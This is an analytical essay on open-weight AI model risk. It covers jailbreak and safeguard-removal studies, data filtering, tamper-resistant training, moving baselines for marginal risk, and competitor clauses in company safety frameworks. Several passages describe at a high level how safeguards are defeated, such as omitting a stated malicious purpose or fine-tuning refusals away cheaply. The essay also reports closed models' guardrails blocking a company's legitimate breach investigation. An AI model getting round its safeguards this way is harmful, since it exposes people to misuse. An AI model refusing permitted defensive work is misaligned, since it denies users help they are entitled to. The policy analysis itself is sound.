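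CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, where CAISI stated no malicious purpose and allowed up to 300 turns per task. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

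The two evaluations are consistent if GLM-5.2 responds mainly to users' stated intentions. SaferAI's "dual-use" biology tasks were, by definition, ones a legitimate researcher might also set. An attacker can easily get around a model that refuses only when someone admits to planning a crime by not mentioning the plan.

CAISI tested the American models with their public filters on, and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the model's refusal training intact. This is the right set-up for estimating marginal risk because a criminal would face the same conditions, though it is unfair to Z.ai as a test of its hosted service. CAISI calls its results a lower bound because an attacker could also remove the refusal training.

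#### DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.3

FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* describes three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro that required no machine learning expertise and succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, although jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. CAISI, for example, often saw less detail from GLM-5.2 when it used one. FAR.AI attacked V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official service, where DeepSeek could have added filters like Anthropic's, so open weights don't explain all of this weakness.

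*AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8 held up much better than the three open-weight models against automated attacks that adapted to the target model's responses. Superagent, which ran the study, thinks one reason is what models expose in their visible reasoning. Ubicloud, a cloud company, paid for the study and published it.

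The comparison with GLM-5.3 matters most because that model is much better at building attacks. Fasano and colleagues found that the simple techniques that usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards never worked on safeguarded Claude models. They were testing their own employer's product, and a fairer comparison would have used the best known attack on each model. Still, someone with the weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can remove the safeguards. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of doing this to GLM-5.3 at about $1,200.

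GLM-5.3 was close in capability to the restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. For someone Anthropic would never have approved to use Mythos Preview, the alternative to GLM-5.3 was a weaker public model with filters. On a harder test of taking control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

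### What can protect weights after release?

Most of the safeguards that made closed models safer do not carry over to open-weight models, where a protection can survive only if it is in the weights. Developers can publish a filter along with the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that users can easily switch it off. Mistral, for example, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against written rules. It can help a company protect its own chatbot from misuse by customers, but it can't stop a criminal who runs a model without it. Monitoring and bans also require control over access, as the UK AI Security Institute notes.

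Refusal training changes a model's weights so that it declines some requests, but it leaves the underlying knowledge in place. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured how much dangerous capability safeguards hide. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on dangerous biology, chemistry and cyber skills, with and without their safeguards. The difference grew with model size, so testing an open-weight model with its refusals intact understates what an attacker could get from it, especially if the model is large.

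#### Removing dangerous material from the training data

If a model never learned something dangerous, an attacker has to teach it the missing knowledge, which takes more data and skill than removing a refusal.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. To simulate an attack, they then fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of such text, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack, whereas earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training, had usually failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

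This is the most encouraging result for open weights so far, but it has serious limits:

- *Size.* GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about 46 times as many. Casper and colleagues, who include several authors of the experiment, say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering.
- *Lookup.* The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in front of them, for example through a search tool. A model with a browser may therefore recover some of what the filter removed.
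- *Lost material.* The filter also discarded many harmless documents.
- *Inference.* A capable model may work out some dangerous facts from harmless ones, and nobody can yet predict when.

Filtering can also fail outright, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter a lot, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily compare the cases. Based on the studies so far, they think removing whole scientific or engineering fields works better than removing narrow topics. Removing whole fields seems to have a longer-lasting effect, but it also makes the model less useful to legitimate scientists.

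Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can work for hacking. Knowing how to exploit a flaw overlaps heavily with knowing how to fix it. GLM-5.3 is a discouraging example, since its gains in hacking came from post-training alone. To prevent such gains, a developer would have to remove much of what makes a model a good programmer. Filtering therefore looks promising for biology but much less so for cyberattacks, even though the evidence that open weights add risk is stronger for cyberattacks and no one has yet shown that they add risk in biology.

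#### Making safeguards harder to train away

Developers can also try to train a model so that later fine-tuning won't easily undo its safeguards. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* by simulating attacks during training and rewarding the model for withstanding them. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

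*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) then re-examined this method and an earlier one. Small changes to the attack, such as a different random order for the training examples, could defeat the protection. The original tests were honest, but an attacker can try many variations and needs only one that works.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so these techniques can at best make an attack burdensome. That would still help, since few criminals would pay if removing the safeguards of GLM-5.3 cost $1 million instead of $1,200. But as Tse and colleagues point out, one person who did pay could publish the altered weights for everyone else. A single successful attack is therefore a bigger concern for an open developer than for a closed one, which mostly has to worry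 about how many attackers can break its defences.

### Do refusals mainly get in the way of defenders?

Supporters of open weights reply that strict safeguards also do harm, and they have a good example. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its systems after the guardrails on American models blocked its requests for help. Investigating an attack involves reading malicious code and working out what it does, which a filter can easily misclassify as planning an attack. The refusals that kept SaferAI from finishing its benchmark would presumably also frustrate a hospital's security team.

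Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Next Web reports both views. Papadatos's point about speed doesn't address the Hugging Face case, in which the defender needed help that day and only the open-weight model gave it.

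The case is a good argument for the benefits of open weights, but it doesn't lower their marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues treated benefits and marginal risk separately, and a release can add considerable risk and still be worthwhile. Closed developers can provide some of the same benefit by giving known defenders a more permissive model, as OpenAI does, but a company has to register before the emergency, and small teams may not qualify. Researchers also need the weights themselves for some work, and Casper and colleagues mention independent safety research that R1's release made possible.

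The objection is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. Millions of programmers have ordinary reasons to ask about software flaws. Far fewer people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and most of them work for institutions that can vouch for them. The measured burden of Anthropic's filters on everyone else was small.

### Would a determined attacker get past closed safeguards anyway?

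Some attackers would get past the stronger safeguards on closed models. Nobody has shown that any closed model can resist a skilled team with enough time, and a state that wants to misuse one will probably succeed. For such attackers, an open-weight model of equal ability adds little beyond privacy.

But safeguards can reduce harm without stopping everyone. In the invented example, strong safeguards still let 200 of the 1,000 people through, and the open release matters because the other 800 can use it. Attackers who get through a closed model's safeguards also risk losing access halfway, as happened to the group that used Claude Code for espionage. They have to find another jailbreak when the developer fixes the first, while an attacker who has removed the safeguards from a downloaded model never has to do it again.

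A better version of the objection is that people stopped by closed safeguards may also be unable to use the best open-weight models. Tse and colleagues write that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and modify that the risk from them is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. These attackers are also the most likely to defeat a closed model's filters. If the attackers able to use the best open-weight models were the same ones able to defeat those filters, better closed safeguards would raise the marginal risk much less than the invented example suggests.

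The early record gives this view some support. By 6 October 2026, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Nathan Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models, according to *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026). But a month is a short time for such evidence to appear.

Hosting companies also make the two groups less alike. They run large open-weight models for anyone who pays, so a customer needs neither servers nor much skill. The hosts that Ament and colleagues used for their Firefox experiment did nothing to stop it. Hosts could add filters and identity checks like those of closed developers. These measures wouldn't stop anyone who runs a model on their own servers, but they would restore some protection against less capable attackers, for whom closed safeguards make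 the most difference.

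## What happens when each release becomes the next one's baseline?

Developers and governments compare new open-weight models with closed models and with the open-weight models already available. The second baseline changes whenever someone publishes better weights. NTIA made this second comparison a condition of marginal risk in 2024, and OpenAI relied on it when it released gpt-oss. The comparison is a sensible way to judge a single release, but if it is the only test, total risk can keep growing while every release passes.

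### How ten small steps add up

Suppose a country suffers 100 successful cyberattacks a year, and each new open-weight model raises the number by 3% compared with the models already out. After *n* releases, the yearly number of attacks is:

*100 × 1.03ⁿ*

The first release brings the number of attacks to 103, the second to about 106 and the tenth to about 134. Each of the ten developers can truthfully report an increase of only 3%, yet attacks have risen by 34%. The rise is more than 30% because each 3% applies to a total that earlier releases have already raised, and after 24 releases attacks have doubled.

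Suppose the government investigates any increase of 10% or more. It never investigates if it compares each model only with the one before. If it uses the original 100 attacks as the baseline instead, it investigates at the fourth release, when attacks reach about 113.

In practice, nobody could measure a 3% increase. Even Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success. A developer that treats "no significant difference" as "no difference" could overlook a real increase at ten releases in a row.

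Recent gains in hacking ability have been much larger. The score on the ExploitGym benchmark nearly doubled from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3, and nearly doubled again from Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3. The weights of all three came out within about eleven weeks, so even someone who compared each model only with the last would have noticed the increases. The moving baseline is a bigger problem for the next model. If it solved 135 tasks, it would improve on GLM-5.3's 130 by less than 4% and might look harmless, although it would solve more than three times as many as GLM-5.2 did in June. These scores measure capability, and risk may not rise in proportion.

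### One release, three verdicts

The choice of baseline can also change the verdict on a single release. Suppose criminals carry out 150 successful attacks a year once a new open-weight model is available. The table compares that invented figure with three scenarios in which the model was not released.

| Baseline | Attacks without the release | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Technology before language models | 100 | 50% |
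| The best closed model, with its safeguards | 125 | 20% |
| The best open-weight model already released | 147 | 2% |

One analyst could call the model a serious danger, another a moderate risk and a third harmless, all from correct calculations. Each figure is useful for a different decision. A hospital deciding how much to spend on security needs the 50%, because it faces all the attacks, whatever their cause. Someone asking how much open weights harm society, compared with having only closed models, needs the 20%. A government deciding whether to block this release needs the 2%, because the earlier models will stay available either way.

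A 2025 workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use, which leaves a developer free to choose the one that makes its model look least risky.

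Other industries also compare new products with existing ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), mention a European transport principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This works well for trains, partly because a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas a new open-weight model adds to the models already in circulation. The transport rule also forbids any increase in danger, while a developer that calls a 3% increase insignificant allows some.

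### What the International AI Safety Reports say

The International AI Safety Reports, expert reviews chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, helped spread the idea of marginal risk. Williams and colleagues cite the January 2025 edition as a sign that the idea was becoming more common in AI. Tse and colleagues draw on the same edition when they advise developers to weigh the added risk of an open release against its added benefit. They note that people with different risk tolerances will reach different conclusions about the same model.

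The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents marginal risk as "one approach" to judging open-weight models, not the agreed standard. It says the approach is complex in practice because a release's effect depends on the context and is hard to estimate in advance. It also warns that small increases can "compound over time into substantial increases in total risk" even if each release looks acceptable.

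In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues measured marginal risk against a baseline of *closed* models or pre-existing technologies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a slightly different baseline, "existing models or other technologies", which includes earlier open-weight models. This wording is closer to NTIA's, and it makes the warning about accumulation more necessary.

Tse and colleagues repeat that warning, so Z.ai, a Chinese developer of leading open-weight models, has now endorsed it. The agreement is encouraging, but it rests on reasoning rather than measurement. Nobody has added up the marginal risk of the releases since Llama 2, and Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

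### Can a company relax its safeguards because of a rival?

Several developers have written comparisons with rivals into their safety frameworks, which are their plans for handling severe risks. Williams and colleagues found such comparisons, explicit or implicit, at six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's clause is the clearest. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause. OpenAI attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the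 rival's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

The last condition is easy to meet if the rival's model is open-weight. Users can remove that model's safeguards, so almost any filter on a closed model would be more protective. The condition about overall risk is then almost the only real constraint.

It is also harder to meet than it looks. In the earlier invented example of weak and strong closed safeguards, a company that relaxed its safeguards because an open-weight model was already out would raise the total from 120 attacks a year to 190, since the closed model is more capable and more people could misuse it. Relaxing them would make no difference only if the open-weight model were just as capable and attackers could easily switch to it.

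Williams and colleagues list similar conditions. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The authors doubt all three, and note that moving from a closed model to an open-weight one can be especially difficult. Harms from accidents, such as bad medical advice, also tend to grow with the number of people using poorly protected models, whoever released the first one.

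#### Other companies' versions

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows weaker protection against theft for a model whose capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" that have weaker security. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study of 12 companies, that this version also lets the company justify deployment by comparison with competitors. They consider this change a weakening of the framework.

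Under Meta's first framework, from February 2025, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, two equally dangerous models released by different companies would both fall short of the threshold, because either one could enable the scenario without the other. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, also considers what a model adds to "currently available open-weights models".

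Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

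#### Has anyone used such a clause?

As of October 2025, Williams and colleagues had named no case of a company invoking such a clause. OpenAI did not need its clause for gpt-oss, because it judged that even the maliciously fine-tuned model stayed below its High threshold. If OpenAI invokes the clause, outsiders should be able to tell, because the company has promised to announce it publicly. A comparison like Microsoft's would be much harder for outsiders to spot, because it is made during the assessment, before anyone decides which safeguards a model needs.

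The closest thing to a real case is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company reasoned that, given the competition, blindly keeping such a commitment would not make the world safer. Anthropic rewrote its rules rather than using an exception, but the reasoning is much the same. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

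These clauses also link the two moving baselines. A strong open-weight release gives closed developers a reason to relax their safeguards. If they do, closed models become more dangerous, and the next open-weight model adds less risk relative to them. Marginal risk then looks lower in both comparisons, even though attackers have more help than before. There is no evidence so far that this has happened, and closed safeguards against biological and cyber misuse have mostly become stronger.

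### If a release adds nothing, why withhold it?

There is a strong case for comparing a release with what is already available. If anyone can download an equally dangerous model today, withholding a second one prevents no attacks and deprives society of its benefits, such as lower prices, a better licence or support for another language. A rule against the second release would also protect the first developer from competition, rewarding it for releasing a dangerous model early.

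The accumulation argument doesn't refute this. In the example of the ten releases, every model added 3%, and a careful analyst would record 3% each time. The error is rounding it down to zero. The total also doesn't have to keep rising, because defences can improve between releases. If better defences cut attacks by 3% after each of the ten releases, the country would end up with about 99 attacks a year, slightly fewer than at the start.

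The objection also applies less to Kapoor and colleagues than to some of the people who adopted their idea. Neither of their two main baselines changes merely because someone releases another open-weight model. They also allowed analysts to use other baselines, including "possibly hypothetical" ones, so comparing a 2026 model with the world of 2023 fits their method. The final step of that method is to state assumptions about how technology will develop and how quickly attackers will adapt, and a warning about future releases belongs there.

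But the defence covers only releases that add nothing, and these are probably rare. A new model that scores the same as existing ones on benchmarks can still add risk if it is cheaper to run, easier to fine-tune or better known. Even gpt-oss, which OpenAI thought added little, was clearly better than its open-weight rivals at troubleshooting laboratory protocols.

The defence is also weak when several developers are about to release models. Suppose two companies plan to publish equally dangerous models in the same week. Each can argue that its release adds no risk because the other's is coming, and if both believe this, the public gets two dangerous models when it might have had none. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could claim that the worker would have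 fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all the operators liable, because none would be liable under the usual test of whether the harm would have happened without the defendant.

A developer should therefore count only models that people can already download. A rival's announced plans are a reason to talk to the rival, and perhaps to the government, before either developer releases a model.

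### How could the method be repaired?

#### Keep one baseline fixed

The simplest fix is to report two figures for every release, one against the best open-weight model available and one against a baseline fixed at a particular date, such as the technology of 2023. In the ten-release example, the last developer would then report increases of 3% and 34%. The first figure is relevant to whether to publish the model, and the second to how urgently society needs better defences.

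A fixed baseline gets harder to test against over time. Researchers can still give a control group only a search engine, but they have to keep AI tools away from people who use them every day. Old benchmark scores are easier to preserve, but a test can't measure further progress once new models solve it completely.

A limit on acceptable risk can also serve as the fixed point. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit risk tolerance makes any weakening of standards visible. Every company they assessed scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining what they meant.

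Tse and colleagues propose "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, which could serve the same purpose. But they also base the amount of testing on how close an open-weight model comes to the leading closed ones, and that gap changes as closed models improve. A model with GLM-5.3's hacking ability might need only light checks in 2028 if closed models had pulled far ahead by then, even though it could do as much damage as in 2026. Lighter checks are safe only if defences have kept up, so a developer would have to check the model against the red lines before considering its distance from the frontier.

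#### Set a cumulative budget

A government could also cap the total increase from all releases over a fixed starting point. With a 20% cap, the first six releases in the example would be allowed, since their combined increase is 19.4%, but the seventh would exceed the cap.

A budget deals with accumulation directly, but it would be very hard to run. Nobody can measure the individual entries well enough to add them up. Developers would have an incentive to publish quickly, before competitors used up the allowance, and the seventh developer could fairly complain that its model was no worse than the other six. A national budget also would not bind developers abroad. A budget therefore seems more useful as an alarm than as a quota. When the estimated total passed 20%, the government would review its defences and its rules for the next release, whoever caused the increase.

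#### Reassess after release

A model can become more dangerous after its release as people learn how to fine-tune it or connect it to better tools. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the right threshold for release. If a published model proves unacceptably dangerous, they would shift responsibility for responding to hosting platforms and other parties.

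Reassessment is probably the easiest of these fixes to adopt, because a government institute can do it without a developer's permission. The institute can download the leading open-weight models every six months, run the same tests with safeguards removed, and publish the results beside the figures for the original baseline. The results would come too late to prevent the release of the models tested, but early enough to show how far the baseline had moved before the next developer used it.

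Total risk may still reach a dangerous level even when the next release adds almost nothing. Blocking that release would do little good, and only better defences could reduce the risk. For that reason, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state their baseline, disclose more about risk factors, and prepare ways to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

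## How did the authors, their critics and governments change their views?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the researchers who proposed the marginal risk framework, no longer assume that AI will leave the balance between attackers and defenders largely unchanged. They still oppose restrictions on open weights, but for a different reason. Their critics' boldest forecast, that open weights would let more people obtain pandemic viruses, remains untested. Companies and governments changed their positions more sharply than the researchers did, mostly because of competition and seldom because of new evidence on misuse.

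### From thin evidence to stronger defences

Kapoor and Narayanan, both computer scientists at Princeton, co-wrote the 2023 brief and the 2024 paper. They then rested their case mainly on the lack of evidence. In *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?* they warned against policies that would curb the benefits of open models without reducing the harms. One of their examples was CivitAI, a site for sharing image models, where users could offer bounties for the best model for making nonconsensual pornography of real people. Rules for developers of large language models would not have affected that market.

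They set out a broader theory in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, and expected its effects on the economy to take decades. For catastrophic risks, they recommended resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They argued that drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

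A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that slow adoption by businesses does little to reduce the risk from criminals. They returned to misuse in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* in May 2026. They were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that the government might have to stop companies from selling AI products that are too dangerous.

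Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restriction works best when an attacker needs something scarce. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, and even so, controlling them has taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. AI has no such physical bottleneck. The core techniques are well known, and the two authors put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. A government would have to restrict open weights, then access to capable closed models, and perhaps license every release to keep a dangerous capability from spreading. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such measures to say where the restrictions should stop.

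Since all this would gain only a few months, they would rather put the effort into defences. They want schools, hospitals and power grids to get help testing their systems with AI. They also want bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, to cover more than technology companies' products. On biology, they still argue, as in 2024, that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They want better screening of DNA orders, and they want trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help.

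Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their view on hacking. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan write that AI "might once again upset the offense-defense balance", and that poorly defended institutions will be at real risk. They recall the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines before defenders caught up. They accept that restricting access to advanced models may help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders more time.

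Their advice on open weights could stay the same because it no longer depends on the risk being low. A restriction that works for only a few months may not be worth imposing, even if the danger is serious.

The weak point in the case for resilience is that the defences may never be built. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming", and explain that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas the president can act alone to restrict a few companies. If nobody pays for the defences, a delay of a few months is worth more than Kapoor and Narayanan allow. Anthropic's partners, for example, made good use of their head start with Claude Mythos Preview. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restriction is brittle, because one breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat it. That is a good reason not to depend on restriction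 alone, but a government could still restrict models while it builds resilience.

They also repeat their comparison with fuzzers, which have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years and which defenders have used to their advantage. The comparison looks weaker than it did in May, now that GLM-5.3 has turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks. That experiment came five months after the essay, so it would be unfair to assume they would still make the same argument today.

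### The Stanford authors and the critics

In 2023 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called the evidence of marginal risk "quite limited". Bommasani was later a lead writer of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned. Two other Stanford authors, Percy Liang and Daniel Ho, also contributed. The group wrote that the evidence of AI models helping novices with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons had grown, even since its draft that March.

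The two statements are compatible because the California group was writing about the most capable models in general, not about the risk that open weights add. The group also relied partly on developers' own reports, and Anthropic and OpenAI had tightened their safeguards as a precaution, without proof of uplift. It recommended more transparency, outside testing and incident reporting, none of which requires a ban on publishing weights.

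Bommasani and two co-authors from the 2024 paper, Kevin Klyman and Peter Henderson, then wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* with Stephen Casper and others. Their co-authors included Elizabeth Seger and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known advocates of caution about open release. The group wrote that the added risk of open weights was still unclear and that fine-tuning can undo safeguards.

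The point about safeguards was not new to Henderson, who had co-written the 2023 experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The joint paper is better evidence of agreement about what researchers need to find out than of anyone changing their views.

In 2024, Stanford HAI asked for open release to continue "absent evidence of marginal risk". Its director, James Landay, defended openness on other grounds in *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*, published in August 2026. He argued that without openness, a few closed companies would decide who gets access, at what price and with whose values built in. He also criticised open-weight developers for keeping their training data secret, because without it outsiders can run a model but cannot find out why it behaves as it does. Landay did not co-write the marginal-risk papers, so his argument shouldn't be taken as the view of those who did.

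### Which of the critics' forecasts came true?

Anjali Gopal, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues made the boldest forecast in October 2023, when their MIT study concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would give more people the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however robust the safeguards. They based this on an experiment in which participants used two versions of Llama 2 to try to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary version usually refused to help, but a version retrained to comply gave some participants nearly all the key information.

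They were right about the safeguards, which users can still remove from open-weight models. The claim about pandemic agents is harder to judge. Open-weight models now do well on biology tests, but the 2025 laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices. The lack of a known attack doesn't refute the forecast, which concerned future models in general, and nobody has run the laboratory trial with a model from late 2026.

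Seger and colleagues were more cautious in 2023. They thought some models likely to appear soon might be too dangerous to release openly, and suggested alternatives such as staged release. Evidence on hacking has since given this view some support. Z.ai took a similar approach with GLM-5.3, letting selected security partners test the model before it published the weights. Nobody has yet shown that publishing them caused the kind of extreme harm Seger and colleagues had in mind.

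Bengio wrote in July 2024 that sharing models had been beneficial so far but could become too dangerous as they grew more capable, and that companies should not decide when that point had come. The expert panel he chairs now warns in its reports that small increases in risk can add up. This is consistent with his earlier view, though the panel's wording is a compromise, not his own forecast.

Some of the clearest changes of view have come from supporters of open weights. Nathan Lambert, who builds open language models, published *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* in Interconnects in April 2026. He thought most of the alarm was mistaken, but he called the prospect of an open-weight model as capable as Mythos "more nuanced" than earlier scares, because the danger to computer systems was real and present, while the fears about GPT-4 and biology had been more hypothetical.

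Six months later, in the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) and his colleague Florian Brand discussed whether they had been wrong about open-weight models and cybersecurity. They recorded it in the week of the PHP emergency. The discussion does not mean they had concluded they were wrong, and Lambert had argued earlier that month that the lack of known attacks with GLM-5.3 weakened the case for a ban. But the discussion, unlike most changes in company policy, was prompted by events in cybersecurity.

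### OpenAI and Meta swap places, then meet

In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that open-sourcing AI was a bad idea and that this would be completely obvious to everyone within a few years. His forecast proved wrong even within OpenAI, where chief executive Sam Altman wrote on Reddit on 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

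Altman presented the release as a chance for the world to build on American technology with democratic values. The timing of the Reddit comment also suggests that R1 had made staying closed look like a disadvantage. Safety tests helped determine whether and when OpenAI could publish the model, but they don't explain why it wanted to. In July Altman postponed the release for more tests, pointing out that nobody can take weights back. The malicious fine-tuning study then gave OpenAI grounds to go ahead.

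Meta became more cautious about open releases. When it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg called open source "the path forward" and argued that it would be safer than the alternative. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed platform. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta then kept the first Muse Spark model closed.

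By August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg was arguing for openness again. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) describes his long essay, which warned against a few companies, institutions or governments controlling superintelligence and recommended ways to keep the US ahead of China. The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open model that runs on a personal computer.

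The larger release followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two Apple desktop computers. That makes it harder to argue that only well-funded attackers can run the largest open-weight models. Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public, and reported that the model met the thresholds in Meta's risk framework. The model card included detailed results, but Meta promised to publish the full evaluation report later, so anyone could download the weights before outsiders could check the whole assessment.

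Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, rightly stresses the conditions Meta attached to the release. According to Lambert, companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement once they pass $20 million in revenue. This clause protects Meta's income but has no effect on criminals.

Meta also kept its best model private. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Muse Wonder, which is more advanced than Muse Spark Open, would stay closed, and that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as reasons. OpenAI had similarly published gpt-oss while keeping stronger models closed. Withholding the best models could reflect concern about misuse, a wish to protect a company's most valuable product, or both, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive counts.

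### Washington's two debates

NTIA's plan to monitor open-weight models came out of an order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The new administration published its AI Action Plan that July. The plan left the choice between open and closed release to the developer and promised to support open models, partly because of their "geostrategic value". Like NTIA, it imposed no restrictions on weights, but NTIA had found too little evidence to justify any, whereas the Action Plan mainly treated open models as something the US should lead in.

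The plan did contain two measures that the 2024 authors could welcome. It gave CAISI the job of evaluating advanced models for national security risks, and it called for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

#### A ban on Chinese models

The argument became much sharper after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Within days, officials were reportedly considering whether to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected the administration to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to them. Uren thought the aim was to protect investment in American models. The same week, the White House accused a Chinese startup of stealing American technology, according to SecureWorld's *The AI Industry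 Just Picked a Side* (2026).

A ban on use by American companies would have done little about marginal risk. Ransomware gangs would ignore it, and foreign attackers would not be subject to it. Businesses, hospitals and security teams would obey it, so the country would lose benefits while most of the misuse risk remained. A ban makes more sense as trade policy, or as protection against hidden flaws in Chinese software.

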